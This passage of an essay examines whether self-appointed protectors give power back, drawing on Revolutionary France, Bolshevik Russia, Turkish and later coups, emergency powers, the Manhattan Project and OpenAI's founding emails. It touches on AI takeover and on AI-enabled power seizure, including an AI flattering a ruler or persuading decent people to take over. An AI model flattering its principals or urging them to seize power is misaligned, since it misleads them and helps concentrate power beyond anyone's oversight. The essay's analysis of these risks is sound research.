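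His case then depends on the ruler taking honest advice, but See and colleagues found that power makes people less inclined to listen, even if the adviser is truthful. Herd admits that leaders tend to collect flatterers, commit further to bad decisions and avoid people who raise painful questions, and that they might tell the AI to flatter them. He expects that a ruler would remember giving such an order, and thinks that deliberate self-deception is a weakness unlikely in the kind of person who seizes control. But a ruler convinced of his moral mandate might not see the order as self-deception, because he would think he was telling the AI to stop repeating his enemies' errors.

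Herd had worked out his view in a written debate with a forum member called cousin_it about the danger of letting one person or a small group command a powerful AI. They still disagreed after a month and about ten rounds of drafts. Cousin_it pointed out that King Leopold II treated Belgians well while his regime brutalised the Congolese, and argued that this was because he had more power over the Congolese. Herd blames the rubber trade, which wouldn't matter to a ruler with unlimited wealth. Cousin_it's other example is harder to explain away, because the early United States treated Native Americans terribly despite having little need of their labour. Herd says that settlers wanted their land, but a ruler with unlimited wealth may also want people's land for some purpose, and could mistreat them to get it without hating them.

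Another participant doubted that comfort leads to moral growth. Few people would expect a three-year-old to grow into a wise adult if he got everything he asked for and never met a difficulty unless he requested one. An adult ruler starts with more sense, but to grow, he too would have to keep choosing discomfort when nothing forced him to.

### Who would end up with it

Herd's estimate also depends on who gets the power. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson argues that we should consider the kind of person who would actually seize control of the world, rather than an average human, because people vary enormously in how kind they are. He expects that person to be worse than average and more likely to have the "dark triad" traits of narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. He leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad, partly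 because developers train AI systems to be kind and can watch them more closely than anyone can watch a person.

Davidson concedes part of Herd's case. Ruthless people often hurt others to get something, so a ruler who already had everything might behave better once his power was secure. But a sadistic or vengeful ruler would still hurt people, because he wants them to suffer.

The effect of selection is easy to underestimate. In the debate, Herd guesses that fewer than 1% of people are malevolent, perhaps far fewer, and agrees that they are overrepresented among the powerful. If the true figure were 1% and malevolent people were no more likely than others to end up in control, the chance of getting one would be 1%, the bottom of Herd's range. If they were ten times as likely, it would be about 9%, and if they were thirty times as likely, about 23%. If only one person in a thousand is malevolent,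 the last two figures fall to about 1% and 3%. Nobody knows how common malevolence is or how strong the selection is, so Herd's range is possible, but only if selection is fairly weak or malevolence is very rare.

The calculation also leaves out well-meaning rulers who are badly wrong, such as Mill's example of Marcus Aurelius, who would not have been counted as malevolent. Herd himself lists this danger, giving the example of a decent person who never recognises that conscious AIs can suffer.

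Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that he used to think the best way to stop bad people from seizing power with AGI was to make sure good people built it first. He now expects conditions to be chaotic enough that "even good guys will be tempted to abuse their power".

One commenter raised a different problem with Herd, that good people might refuse to take over even if they could do it without bloodshed. Herd agreed, but thought they would "get over their deontological hangups" once their AI told them that holding back would probably lead to something much worse. People who aren't ruthless would then be willing to take over too. But to accept the AI's argument, which is the guardian's argument, they would have to set aside the scruples that made them safer candidates than the people Davidson is worried about.

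## Whether protectors give power back

A decent person who gets over those scruples and takes power to see everyone through an emergency will probably promise to give it back, as the engineer means to return her keys on Thursday. The promise matters because people can accept a much riskier protector for three days than for thirty years. Most Roman dictators kept such promises, but they had narrow tasks and no armies of their own, while modern protectors have often had large tasks and their own armies.

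### France, 1793 to 1794

In the spring of 1793, the French Republic was at war with most of its neighbours, peasants in the Vendée had risen against it, and one of its leading generals had just gone over to the Austrians. On 6 April the National Convention, the elected assembly that governed France, set up a Committee of Public Safety. Under the decree, printed in Alpha History's *The Committee of Public Safety is formed (1793)*, the nine members could meet in secret and give urgent orders for the country's defence, but they had to report to the Convention every week and could arrest nobody except government agents. The Committee would exist "only for one month".

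The Convention renewed the Committee of Public Safety's mandate every month, and in July added Maximilien Robespierre, a lawyer whom admirers called the Incorruptible. That summer French voters approved a new democratic constitution, but the deputies put it away in a cedar chest. On 10 October they decreed that the government would be "revolutionary until the peace", and placed ministers and generals under the Committee's supervision. The decree, reproduced in Alpha History's *The National Convention creates emergency government (1793)*, does not specify who would decide that peace had come. The Committee's belief that France was in danger had become the legal basis for governing without the constitution.

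Robespierre defended this kind of government before the Convention on 5 February 1794. By then the government had largely put down the revolts and the threat of invasion had receded, according to the editors' commentary in one translation of the speech, *On Political Morality*. In another translation, *On the Moral and Political Principles of Domestic Policy*, he says that a popular government in a revolution needs both virtue, by which he meant love of the country and its laws, and terror, which he defined as "nothing other than justice, prompt, severe, inflexible". He called the result "liberty's despotism against tyranny".

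The speech uses arguments that make a guardian hard to correct. Robespierre thought the Convention should keep constant watch over every official, and then asked, "what will control it, if not its own virtue?" He also argued that it would be frivolous to think a few victories had ended the danger, because defeated enemies only hide their work better. By that reasoning, victory justified continuing the terror, as defeat would have. Some critics wanted more mercy and others wanted harsher measures, and he accused both of serving the same foreign conspiracy. Within ten weeks of the speech, the government had executed the leaders of both groups.

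The Law of 22 Prairial, named after its date in the revolutionary calendar, followed on 10 June. It made death the only penalty the Revolutionary Tribunal could impose, let jurors convict on "moral" evidence alone, and took away the accused's right to a lawyer. According to the text in Macmillan's *The Law of 22 Prairial (1794)*, the standard of judgment was "the conscience of the jurors, enlightened by love of the Patrie". The crimes it covered included spreading false news and depraving morals. The socialist historian Jean Jaurès wrote in *Socialist History of the French Revolution* that they were vague enough to threaten every man in France, including revolutionaries.

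Editorial commentary in Barère de Vieuzac's *Debate on the Law of 22 Prairial* puts the number of executions in Paris between June and 28 July 1794 at more than 1,300. On 26 June a French army beat the Austrians at Fleurus and opened the way into Belgium, but the executions continued for another month. They slowed only when deputies who feared they would be next had Robespierre arrested on 27 July. He was guillotined the next day, and the Convention repealed the law within a week. The deputies could remove him and repeal the law because the Convention had never stopped meeting. Even so, the constitution of 1793 never came into force.

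Defenders of the Committee can point to the crises it inherited. The introduction to Robespierre's *Speech of February 5, 1794* lists an economic crisis, a war against the great monarchies and an armed uprising, and credits the Committee with bringing stability to France and victory to its armies. That is a good argument for the decree of April 1793, a fair one for October, and a much weaker one for the Prairial law. Robespierre's fear of plots had some basis, since someone had apparently tried to kill him in May, but a country can protect its leaders from assassins without denying every defendant a lawyer. Barère, who sat on the Committee with him, later claimed in his memoirs that its members had spent several evenings discussing how to revoke the law, though by then he had good reason to distance himself from it.

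Historians still disagree about why the Terror happened. According to Gopnik's *Was the French Reign of Terror Really Terrible?*, François Furet and Simon Schama thought it was implicit in the Revolution from the start, while David Andress put more weight on circumstances. A Dublin Review of Books review of Marisa Linton's work describes the Terror as largely improvised, with many of the harshest decrees meant to prevent violence by crowds. Even the Amis de Robespierre, a society of his admirers, gives competing explanations of the Prairial law in *Robespierre et la loi du 22 prairial*. The law may have been meant to empty overcrowded prisons where people feared plots, or to help transfer suspects' property to poor patriots.

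A well-meaning guardian should worry more if Robespierre and his colleagues arrived at dictatorship by responding to one crisis after another than if he had planned it. She may have no such plan herself, but that is little protection if they had none either.

### Russia, 1917 to 1921

Lenin set out the Bolsheviks' theory in *What Is to Be Done?* (1902), before they faced a crisis. He argued that workers left to themselves would form trade unions and ask for better pay, but would not arrive at socialism. A vanguard party of professional revolutionaries had to bring them the idea from outside. This applied premise 2 of the guardian's argument to a whole class of people, but in 1902 it was only an opinion in a pamphlet, and nobody had to obey it.

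Leon Trotsky, who opposed Lenin at the time, predicted in *Our Political Tasks* (1904) that the party's organisation would replace the party, the Central Committee would then replace the organisation, and finally a single dictator would replace the Central Committee. At each stage a smaller group would claim to speak for a larger one that could no longer correct it.

When the Bolsheviks seized power in November 1917, they called their government provisional, to last until an elected Constituent Assembly could meet to write a constitution. They let the election go ahead that month and won about a quarter of the vote. The Socialist Revolutionaries, whose support came mostly from peasants, won the most seats.

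Lenin gave several reasons for not accepting the election result. The Socialist Revolutionaries had split after drawing up their lists of candidates, so voters could not choose between the wing that supported the Bolsheviks and the wing that didn't. He also argued that the soviets, the councils of workers and soldiers, were a higher form of democracy, and that the interests of the revolution ranked above the formal rights of an assembly. The complaint about the lists was reasonable, but the appeal to the revolution's interests would have justified ignoring any result.

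The Assembly met on 18 January 1918 and refused to endorse the Bolshevik programme. The Bolsheviks walked out, and before dawn the sailor in charge of the guard told the chairman to close the session because his men were tired. Soldiers kept the deputies out the next day, and the government dissolved the Assembly. This is the clearest point in the Russian case at which the party treated its own conviction as authority to rule. It had lost the election but kept governing because it believed it understood the voters' interests better than they did.

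Rosa Luxemburg, a Polish-German Marxist, welcomed the revolution but criticised this decision from a German prison. In *The Russian Revolution*, written in 1918, she replied that if the Assembly was out of date, the Bolsheviks should have called a new election. She wrote that freedom is always "freedom for the one who thinks differently". Without elections and a free press, she expected public life to die away until a few dozen party leaders ran everything. She blamed the war and the German occupation for much of what the Bolsheviks had done, but she feared they would turn emergency measures into a permanent doctrine.

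The necessity soon became much greater. White armies attacked from several directions. Britain, France, Japan and the United States sent troops, and in August 1918 a would-be assassin shot and wounded Lenin. The Whites were usually not fighting to bring the Assembly back. Admiral Kolchak took power in Siberia in November 1918 by overthrowing a government that included Socialist Revolutionaries. A Bolshevik could fairly say in 1919 that the alternative to his party's dictatorship was dictatorship by a general. But the party had closed the Assembly before most of this happened, and doing so had given its opponents one of their best reasons to fight.

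The last large White army left Crimea in November 1920. In March 1921 the sailors of the Kronstadt naval base, once among the Bolsheviks' keenest supporters, rebelled and demanded new elections to the soviets by secret ballot. The government crushed the rebellion. In the same month the Tenth Party Congress banned factions, so party members could no longer organise around a rival programme. A secret clause let the leadership expel members of the Central Committee by a two-thirds vote. People in the cities were hungry and peasants were in revolt, so Lenin had reason to fear a split. But the ban had no end date, and it removed the last organised opposition that could have argued that the emergency was over.

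Trotsky helped to bring about a danger he had predicted. He joined the Bolsheviks in 1917, built the Red Army, backed the attack on Kronstadt and supported the ban on factions. Stalin's majority then used the ban against him, and the party expelled him in 1927.

Historians of Russia divide much as historians of the Terror do. Richard Pipes thought the dictatorship followed from Bolshevik ideas and Lenin's character. Alexander Rabinowitch, who studied the party's first year in power in Petrograd, found that it improvised under pressure. The article in the Dublin Review of Books sides with Pipes on this point and says that Lenin, unlike the French, had a blueprint. The timing partly supports both sides. War explains much of what the Bolsheviks did in 1918 and 1919, but they dissolved the Constituent Assembly in January 1918, too early for war to explain it fully, and they banned factions after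 the White armies had lost. In France an elected assembly took back emergency power after little more than a year. The Bolsheviks had abolished theirs, and Russia did not hold another competitive national election for about seventy years.

### The Turkish army's four interventions

Turkey's generals left office several times. Army officers led by Mustafa Kemal Atatürk had founded the republic in 1923, and their successors described the army as the republic's guardian. A law gave the armed forces a duty to protect the republic, and commanders read this as permission to remove governments they thought endangered it.

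| Year | What the army did | Return to elected government | What the army kept or gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Overthrew the prime minister, Adnan Menderes, who was hanged the next year | Elections after 17 months | A National Security Council that gave commanders a formal voice in policy |
| 1971 | Made Süleyman Demirel resign by sending a memorandum | Elections after about two and a half years | A stronger council and tighter limits on civil liberties |
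| 1980 | Took power under General Kenan Evren | Elections after about three years, among parties the generals had approved | A new constitution, immunity, and the presidency for Evren until 1989 |
| 1997 | Used the council to press Necmettin Erbakan, an Islamist prime minister, to resign | No military government | Proof that it could remove a government without taking office |

*Electoral Reversals* (Goemans and Marinov, 2011) describes how General Gürsel wanted a quick return to civilian government after Turkey's 1960 coup, while younger officers wanted to stay and reform the country first. Gürsel's side won. In Peru two years later, the senior general wanted to negotiate with the elected congress, but the younger members of the junta defeated him. A protector who sincerely intends to give power back may therefore lose the argument to colleagues who helped her take it.

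The army's case for intervening was strongest in 1980. Political gangs had killed thousands of people in the preceding years, and parliament had spent months failing to elect a president. The killing fell sharply after the coup. But much of the country had been under martial law since late 1978, and Demirel, whom the army had now removed a second time, asked why soldiers who could stop the violence on 13 September had been unable to stop it on the 11th. His question shows how hard it is to check a claim of necessity when the people who make it also control the response, though it doesn't prove that the generals let the violence get worse on purpose.

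These guardians kept their promise in one sense, since elected politicians soon held office again. But the politicians governed under a constitution the generals had written, and they knew what would happen if they displeased the military. By 1997 the commanders hardly needed to use force. The engineer would have the same kind of power over the valley if she returned her keys but kept copies.

With their veto, the generals also unintentionally gave Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who came from the same Islamist movement as Erbakan, a very good reason to distrust any institution that could remove him. The political scientist Nancy Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, describes how he weakened the courts and the press through laws and a referendum. She notes that leaders who do this are often defending themselves against a repeat of past attacks. Even critics thought some of his measures had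 a democratising side, because they reduced the power of unelected soldiers and officials. After part of the army attempted another coup in 2016, he declared a state of emergency. His government jailed more than 40,000 people and dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs, according to Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). Erdoğan might have sought such powers even if the army had never given him reason to fear removal.

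### Coups that promise elections

Three countries are too few to show how often protectors keep their word, especially when two of them are famous because things went so badly. Bermeo counted coups more systematically. She calls a coup *promissory* if its leaders claim to be defending democracy and publicly promise elections. According to her *Supplemental Material* for the article, the Turkish coups of 1971 and 1980 were both promissory. Only about a third of successful coups against democracies came with such a promise during the Cold War, but 85% did afterwards.

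She then followed the twelve promissory coups that succeeded in democracies between 1990 and 2012. In Haiti the army never held the promised vote, and the elected president returned only after an international intervention. The other eleven coups led to elections. Honduras voted after five months, but Gambia, Pakistan and Fiji (after its 2006 coup) each took more than six years to hold a competitive election.

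Coup leaders or candidates they favoured won about half of the post-coup elections that Western observers considered acceptable. Yahya Jammeh, who had overthrown Gambia's government in 1994, won in 2001 with 53% of the vote. Frank Bainimarama ruled Fiji by decree for over seven years before his party won an election with 59%. These victories may show that the public approved, but the winners had controlled the government for years, and some had chosen who could run.

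Bermeo also asked whether the coups had improved democracy, as their leaders had said they would. Where the coup's side won the election, no country had returned to its earlier level of freedom by the time she wrote, though it was too soon to judge Fiji. Where its opponents won, only Lesotho improved substantially. So the promise came true in one case out of twelve. However, Bermeo compares each country only with its own past, and many of these governments were already in trouble, so they might have become less free even without a coup.

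Goemans and Marinov are more optimistic. They studied the five years after each of more than 200 coups between 1960 and 2001. During the Cold War, the great majority of successful coup leaders kept power. After 1990, 74% of coups led to competitive elections within five years.

The two results can be reconciled, because Goemans and Marinov include coups against dictators, where almost any election is an improvement, and count an election even if the coup leader wins it. Bermeo's cases look much better by that standard, since eight of her twelve countries (67%) held a competitive election within five years. Coup leaders since the Cold War have usually held elections, but those elections have often not been enough to restore what the coup took away.

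### Why they held elections

Goemans and Marinov think outside pressure, rather than greater honesty, made coup leaders more likely to hold elections from around 1990. In their view, Western governments began to withhold aid from countries that held no elections after a coup, and the collapse of the Soviet Union had left those countries with no other source of aid.

In their model, a leader who tries to stay in power without an election succeeds with probability *β*. Success is worth 1 to him and failure 0. If he holds an election, he gets whatever policy the typical voter wants, which is worth *t* to him. He therefore tries to stay if *β* is greater than *t*. For example, if *t* is 0.5 and *β* is 0.7, he tries to stay. If donors then cut off the money he needs to pay his soldiers, and *β* falls to 0.4, he calls an election.

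The same change affects officers who have not yet acted. Suppose a coup has a 60% chance of success. When the leader could expect to stay, attempting one was worth 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.42. Once he expects to hold an election, it is worth only 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.30. An officer who gets 0.35 from the existing government would attempt a coup in the first situation but not in the second. *A coup for democracy?* (Goemans, 2014) reports that coups did become rarer after 1992, and that the remaining plotters tend to want something closer to what voters want. Goemans and Marinov call this kind a "guardian coup", in which the army removes a corrupt or repressive government and promises to hold elections once it has cleaned up the system.

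On this account, guardians gave power back because outsiders could pressure them to, and their character mattered little. This is encouraging for anyone designing safeguards, but the pressure can also disappear, and recent coups in Africa suggest that it has weakened.

Yekple and Mitkov (2026), in *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups*, count eleven coups in Africa between 2020 and 2025. In Chad and Gabon, the leaders held elections that confirmed them in office. Gabon's junta leader put loyalists in charge of drafting a new constitution, resigned from the army, ran for president and won over 90% of the vote. None of the other nine coups had brought back civilian rule by March 2026, and coup leaders now often don't promise it. Several of these governments have found new foreign partners, such as Russia in Mali's case. In the model, an alternative source of money and soldiers raises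 *β* again.

Many citizens had wanted the army to step in only briefly. In surveys by the research network Afrobarometer, 66% of respondents rejected military rule, but 54% would accept a takeover if elected leaders abused their power. Yekple and Mitkov found that most people who would support a coup for that reason also want the soldiers to leave once they have removed the bad leader. Their grievances are often real. In Guinea, President Alpha Condé changed the constitution so he could run for a third term, and his security forces killed protesters. But people who support a short intervention have no way to make the army leave, particularly when it then bans their protests.

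### Emergencies and weak democracies

Most protectors who take extra powers are already in office and do it by declaring an emergency. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) examined sixty democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The first version of the paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), put the figure at 59%.

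These percentages compare two risks, so they don't mean that most emergencies end badly. If a democracy has a 4% chance of starting to decline in an ordinary year, a 75% increase raises it to 7%. The two researchers also report in Good Authority that 86% of the democracies that declined significantly during an emergency eventually collapsed. That figure excludes the many emergencies during which democracy held up.

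It's harder to tell whether the emergency causes the decline. Governments tend to declare emergencies where there are riots, insurgencies or attempted coups, and democracy in those places is often already weak. Suppose there are 80 sturdy democracies, each with a 2% chance of declining this year, and 20 fragile ones, each with a 10% chance. Eight of the sturdy countries and seven of the fragile ones declare an emergency, and the declarations don't change any country's risk. The average risk is then 5.7% among the fifteen countries with an emergency and 3.2% among the other 85, so emergencies would seem to raise the risk by nearly 80%.

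Lührmann and Rooney removed part of this problem by adjusting for other influences on democracy, such as economic development and inequality. But nobody can fully measure how fragile a democracy is, or whether its president was already planning to get rid of the courts. Their first paper compared emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and may also make it worse. Turkey in 2016 fits that description well, because Erdoğan had been weakening the courts for years before he got emergency powers, and then used them to go much further.

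*Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective*, a summary by the Israel Democracy Institute, finds a clear link between emergencies and democratic decline in South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey. Because these five countries were chosen as good places to look for the link, they can show how it works but not how common it is. The evidence on coups also comes from an unrepresentative set of countries. Goemans and Marinov point out that a weak state makes it easier both to seize power and to avoid an election afterwards, so coups are most likely where elections are least likely to follow.

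This only partly helps the guardian's case. Even if emergency powers have no effect on healthy democracies, people are usually asked to grant them when their institutions are under strain. The engineer, for example, wants her exception on the night when the council is least able to enforce its terms.

### When power came back

Some protectors do give power back, or lose it quickly. Indira Gandhi declared an emergency in India in 1975, jailed her opponents and censored the press, then called an election in 1977 and accepted defeat. She may have expected to win. In South Korea, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law one evening in December 2024. Members of the National Assembly got past soldiers and police to reach their chamber, and within about three hours of the declaration they voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. Yoon lifted it before morning, and the Constitutional Court removed him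 from office the following April. The Assembly could act because it could still meet, as the French Convention could in 1794.

Dahl and Gleditsch (2023), in *Clouds with silver linings*, studied coups around the world and found that a coup made democratic change more likely when large numbers of people were mobilised in protest at the time. Without mass protest, a successful coup tended to make the country more autocratic. They argue that a new ruler whose own side is divided has more reason to offer reforms if he also faces crowds that his troops may refuse to shoot. Only 13% of coups happened in the same year as a mass protest movement, so most new rulers did not face that pressure.

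The coups in Mali in 1991 and Greece in 1967, which Goemans and Marinov compare, fit this reasonably well. Both armies overthrew unpopular authorities after months of unrest. In Mali, where the old government had fired on crowds demanding reform, the army soon gave up power through competitive elections. The Greek colonels seized power just before an election they expected the left to win. They held it for seven years, until a disastrous intervention in Cyprus brought them to the edge of war with Turkey.

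The rank of the plotters may matter as well. In *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021) examined 477 coups and attempted coups since 1950, separating those led by officers inside the ruling elite from those led by officers outside it, mostly from the middle and lower ranks. Coups by insiders succeeded more often, but in dictatorships they usually just reshuffled the leadership. Successful coups by outsiders sometimes opened the way to democracy, though they could also lead to a new dictatorship, as Colonel Nasser's did in Egypt.

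Leaders also need to survive giving up power. Dahl and Gleditsch cite research showing that about 2% of leaders who leave office by regular means are in prison or dead within a year, compared with more than a third of those forced out. An orderly exit can therefore be the safest choice for a coup leader, if he can trust his successors. General Salou Djibo of Niger held elections after his coup in 2010, but first secured immunity for himself and his fellow plotters. Such immunity conflicts with the idea that a protector should face an inquiry afterwards. An inquiry that might send her to prison gives her a reason not to leave, but one that can't gives the next protector less to fear. Turkey's voters removed the immunity of the 1980 generals thirty years later, and a court convicted their leader, Kenan Evren, in 2014, when he was 96. Officers elsewhere may have concluded that such guarantees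 don't last.

Portugal had most of these advantages. On 25 April 1974 a group of mainly junior and middle-ranking officers overthrew a dictatorship that had lasted 48 years. They wanted to end the country's colonial wars in Africa and reform the army. Dahl and Gleditsch note that democracy was not among the officers' first aims. Huge crowds came out to celebrate. Some of the officers were close to the Communist Party, and many people feared that one dictatorship would replace another.

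The officers had promised an election within a year and held it on the anniversary. More than nine in ten registered voters took part. The Socialists came first, and the Communists won only about an eighth of the vote. Radical officers did not accept that the result settled who should govern, and the struggle went on through the summer. Dahl and Gleditsch cite research on the anti-communist rallies of 1975, which strengthened the moderates and shifted the balance within the army. In November the moderates defeated a revolt by radical units, and the country elected a parliament and a president the following year.

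Even then the Portuguese officers kept some power. The constitution of 1976 let a military body, the Council of the Revolution, block laws it considered unconstitutional, much like the veto that Turkish generals held for decades. But the constitution also allowed parliament to revise it after the first few years. In 1982 a two-thirds majority abolished the Council, and the officers accepted the decision.

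## Whether acting first keeps power from worse hands

The Portuguese officers gave up their veto to a parliament that most of the country accepted. Many protectors say they have no such successor, and that someone worse will take power if they don't. Suppose the engineer hears that some men from the town plan to dynamite the gates tonight. She thinks the farms will flood either way, but that she could open the gates slowly and call every farm first.

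Her argument works only if the men will do it, if they would do it worse than she would, and if acting first prevents the extra harm. It fails if she could call the police and prevent anyone, including herself, from doing it. In politics and technology, a protector can seldom check these conditions because her rivals are far away and secretive. They may also be reasoning the same way about her.

### Two protectors who would both rather wait

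Imagine two groups, Ash and Birch, that could each build a dangerous technology. Both want only to protect people, and both think it would be safest if nobody built it until people understood it better. But each believes the other would misuse it. The table shows how each group would score the four possible results from 0 to 10.

| | Birch waits | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| **Ash waits** | Ash 10, Birch 10 | Ash 0, Birch 8 |
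| **Ash races** | Ash 8, Birch 0 | Ash 4, Birch 4 |

If Ash races alone, it rates the outcome 8, because it trusts itself with the technology but has had to hurry. If both race, both hurry more and either might win, so Ash rates that outcome 4. The worst outcome for Ash is to wait while Birch builds the technology.

Neither group wants to race if its rival waits, since racing would then bring 8 and waiting would bring 10. Ash's choice therefore depends on *p*, the chance that Birch will wait. Waiting is worth 10*p* to Ash, and racing is worth 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + 4*p*. Waiting is better only if *p* is more than two-thirds. If Ash thinks there is a 60% chance that Birch will wait, waiting is worth 6 and racing is worth 6.4, so Ash races. Birch makes the same calculation about Ash, so both race and get 4, even though both were honest about wanting the 10 they would have got by waiting.

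Game theorists call this an assurance game. The problem gets worse when each group considers the other's doubts. If Ash learns that Birch is only 60% sure of Ash, Ash can work out that Birch will race, and *p* falls to zero.

The result also depends heavily on the 0 Ash gave to Birch winning alone. Suppose Ash thought that outcome would be no worse than a race between them, and scored it 4. Waiting would then be worth 4 + 6*p*, which is never less than 4 + 4*p*, so Ash would have no reason to race. A low opinion of a rival can therefore cause a race even when that opinion is wrong. Since nearly everyone rates themselves as more moral than other people, each group will probably score the other too low. Groups can raise *p* by letting rivals inspect their work. They lower it by planning to get there first, which was one of Critch's objections to pivotal acts.

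### The German bomb

Some rivals do deserve a 0, and Nazi Germany is the obvious example. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2015) describes in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* how fear of a German atomic bomb led émigré physicists such as Leo Szilard to press the American and British governments to start work on their own bombs. The fear peaked in mid-1942. Arthur Compton, the physicist who led the bomb research in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943".

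Compton had no intelligence about the German programme. He assumed that German scientists were as capable as his own, which was reasonable, but the warning also helped him get the faster American programme he wanted. At about the same time, the Germans decided that a bomb would take an immense effort and that nobody else was likely to manage it during the war. They kept up a fairly small research programme. Walker argues in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb* that it was still a weapons programme and that its scientists knew what they were doing, so the Allies weren't foolish to worry.

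By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German work was going nowhere. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, thought this was probably right but replied that "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion". In late November 1944, Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of a mission that followed the Allied armies into Europe, concluded from captured documents, laboratories and interviews that Germany had no bomb and wouldn't have one soon. Groves seems to have had doubts until the following spring. Wellerstein observes that a German bomb was so unacceptable that even a slight possibility of one could justify nearly anything.

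### One physicist leaves

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team. Miller (2005), in *Leaving the Manhatten Project*, quotes his original reasoning that the Allies needed a bomb only to threaten retaliation if Germany used one. He never imagined them using it, even against the Germans. In March 1944 he was shocked to hear Groves remark over dinner that the real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. When it became clear late that year that Germany had given up its bomb project, Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account*, "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be". He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

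Almost nobody followed him. Security officers had forbidden him to discuss his reasons with colleagues, and had briefly suspected him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. But he had talked to other scientists before then and did so again long afterwards, and they gave him several reasons for staying:

- The most common was curiosity. They wanted to know whether the calculations were right, and thought they could discuss how to use the bomb after the test.
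- Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, and put off the argument until peace came.
- Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers if they said so.

Rotblat thought most of the scientists had no such scruples and were content to let others decide. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) repeats Richard Feynman's simpler explanation that, in the race to finish, he forgot to think about why he had joined. Rotblat's account is one man's recollection, written forty years later, and Wellerstein points out that he may also have had other reasons for leaving. Rotblat said he couldn't promise to behave differently if a similar situation arose.

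The project's leaders had stopped relying on the German threat as their reason for building the bomb even earlier. In May 1943, members of the Military Policy Committee generally favoured a Japanese fleet as the first target, partly because the Japanese would learn less than the Germans from a bomb that failed to explode. David Hawkins, the Los Alamos historian, told the research institute IEER that the scientists did not know this. In March 1945 Groves recorded an agreement with the undersecretary of war that Germany's defeat would "remove the race element from the picture" but not the need to go ahead. He also worried that if anyone backed out now, it would damage the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work.

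In a speech to the Los Alamos scientists in November 1945, published as *Farewell, Los Alamos* (2023), their former director J. Robert Oppenheimer listed the motives people had given for building the bomb. One was that there was probably no safer place to develop atomic weapons than the United States. This argument is much broader than the one about Hitler because it applies to every possible rival, so nothing learned about a particular country could show that it was time to stop.

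### What the first bomb did to the race

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr saw that the Allies were about to start another race. In 1944 he urged Roosevelt and Churchill to consider telling the Soviet Union about the project, so that countries could begin to agree on controls. In the table's terms, he wanted to raise each side's confidence that the other would wait. Roosevelt listened sympathetically, but Churchill was angry, and in September the two leaders signed a note rejecting the idea. In June 1945 a group of Chicago scientists led by James Franck warned that dropping the bomb on Japan without notice would speed up an arms race and make an agreement harder to reach.

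Soviet spies at Los Alamos had already passed on the bomb's design, so Stalin did not need Bohr to tell him about it. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in 1949, probably a year or two earlier than it could have alone. So the Allied project, which began as a way to keep the bomb from one dangerous dictator, helped another get it. Bohr's plan might have failed too, since Stalin might have cheated on any agreement.

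In 1942 Compton wanted the bomb because Germany might get it first. In 1946 he proposed a world police force armed with atomic bombs, and urged Americans to hurry while they still had a monopoly. Byers quotes him calling this a duty that came with "the power God has seen fit to give us". Oppenheimer had already warned his colleagues against telling other countries "We know what is right" and using the bomb to persuade them.

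The case for starting the project still holds. In 1942 nobody in America could have known that Germany would hold back, and being wrong could have been disastrous. After November 1944, the case for continuing depended on other reasons, mainly the war with Japan, and historians still argue about whether the bomb was needed to end that war. The project's leaders never said in advance what evidence about Germany would be enough for them to stop, so they were not committed to stopping when the evidence came.

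### A Manhattan Project for AI

In May 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote in the message, collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world. A month later he proposed that he, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires should govern the project and decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when that wasn't obvious.

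The rival they had in mind was DeepMind, an AI laboratory that Google had bought in 2014, and its head, Demis Hassabis. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if a company with its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" won. But DeepMind had made Google promise to set up an ethics board as part of the sale, so each side could sincerely see itself as the safer one, much as Ash and Birch do.

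In January 2016 someone outside OpenAI wrote to Elon Musk, one of its founders, that publishing AI research openly, as the company intended, could increase the risk to the world. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied to his colleagues that openness was right for now, partly because it helped with recruitment, and that they could share less of the science as they got closer to building AI. In March Greg Brockman, another founder, suggested a different defence, that many AI systems with about the same capabilities could keep any one bad actor in check.

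By 2017 the founders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars and therefore a company that could make a profit. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, the job of chief executive and, at first, control of the board. On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman told him that this would give him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". In the same message, which OpenAI (2024) published in full, they wrote, "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship. So do we." They therefore thought it would be a bad idea to let Musk become a dictator if he chose to.

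They had applied the argument against Hassabis to Musk, who was on their own side. They didn't accuse him of lying when he said he had no wish to control AGI, but they feared that he would keep control when the time came "despite current intent to the contrary". Premise 3 can fail in the same way. They also admitted that they had nearly accepted, because they were thinking about their own shares, and that success had seemed too "hubristic" to plan for. Musk replied within minutes that discussions were over.

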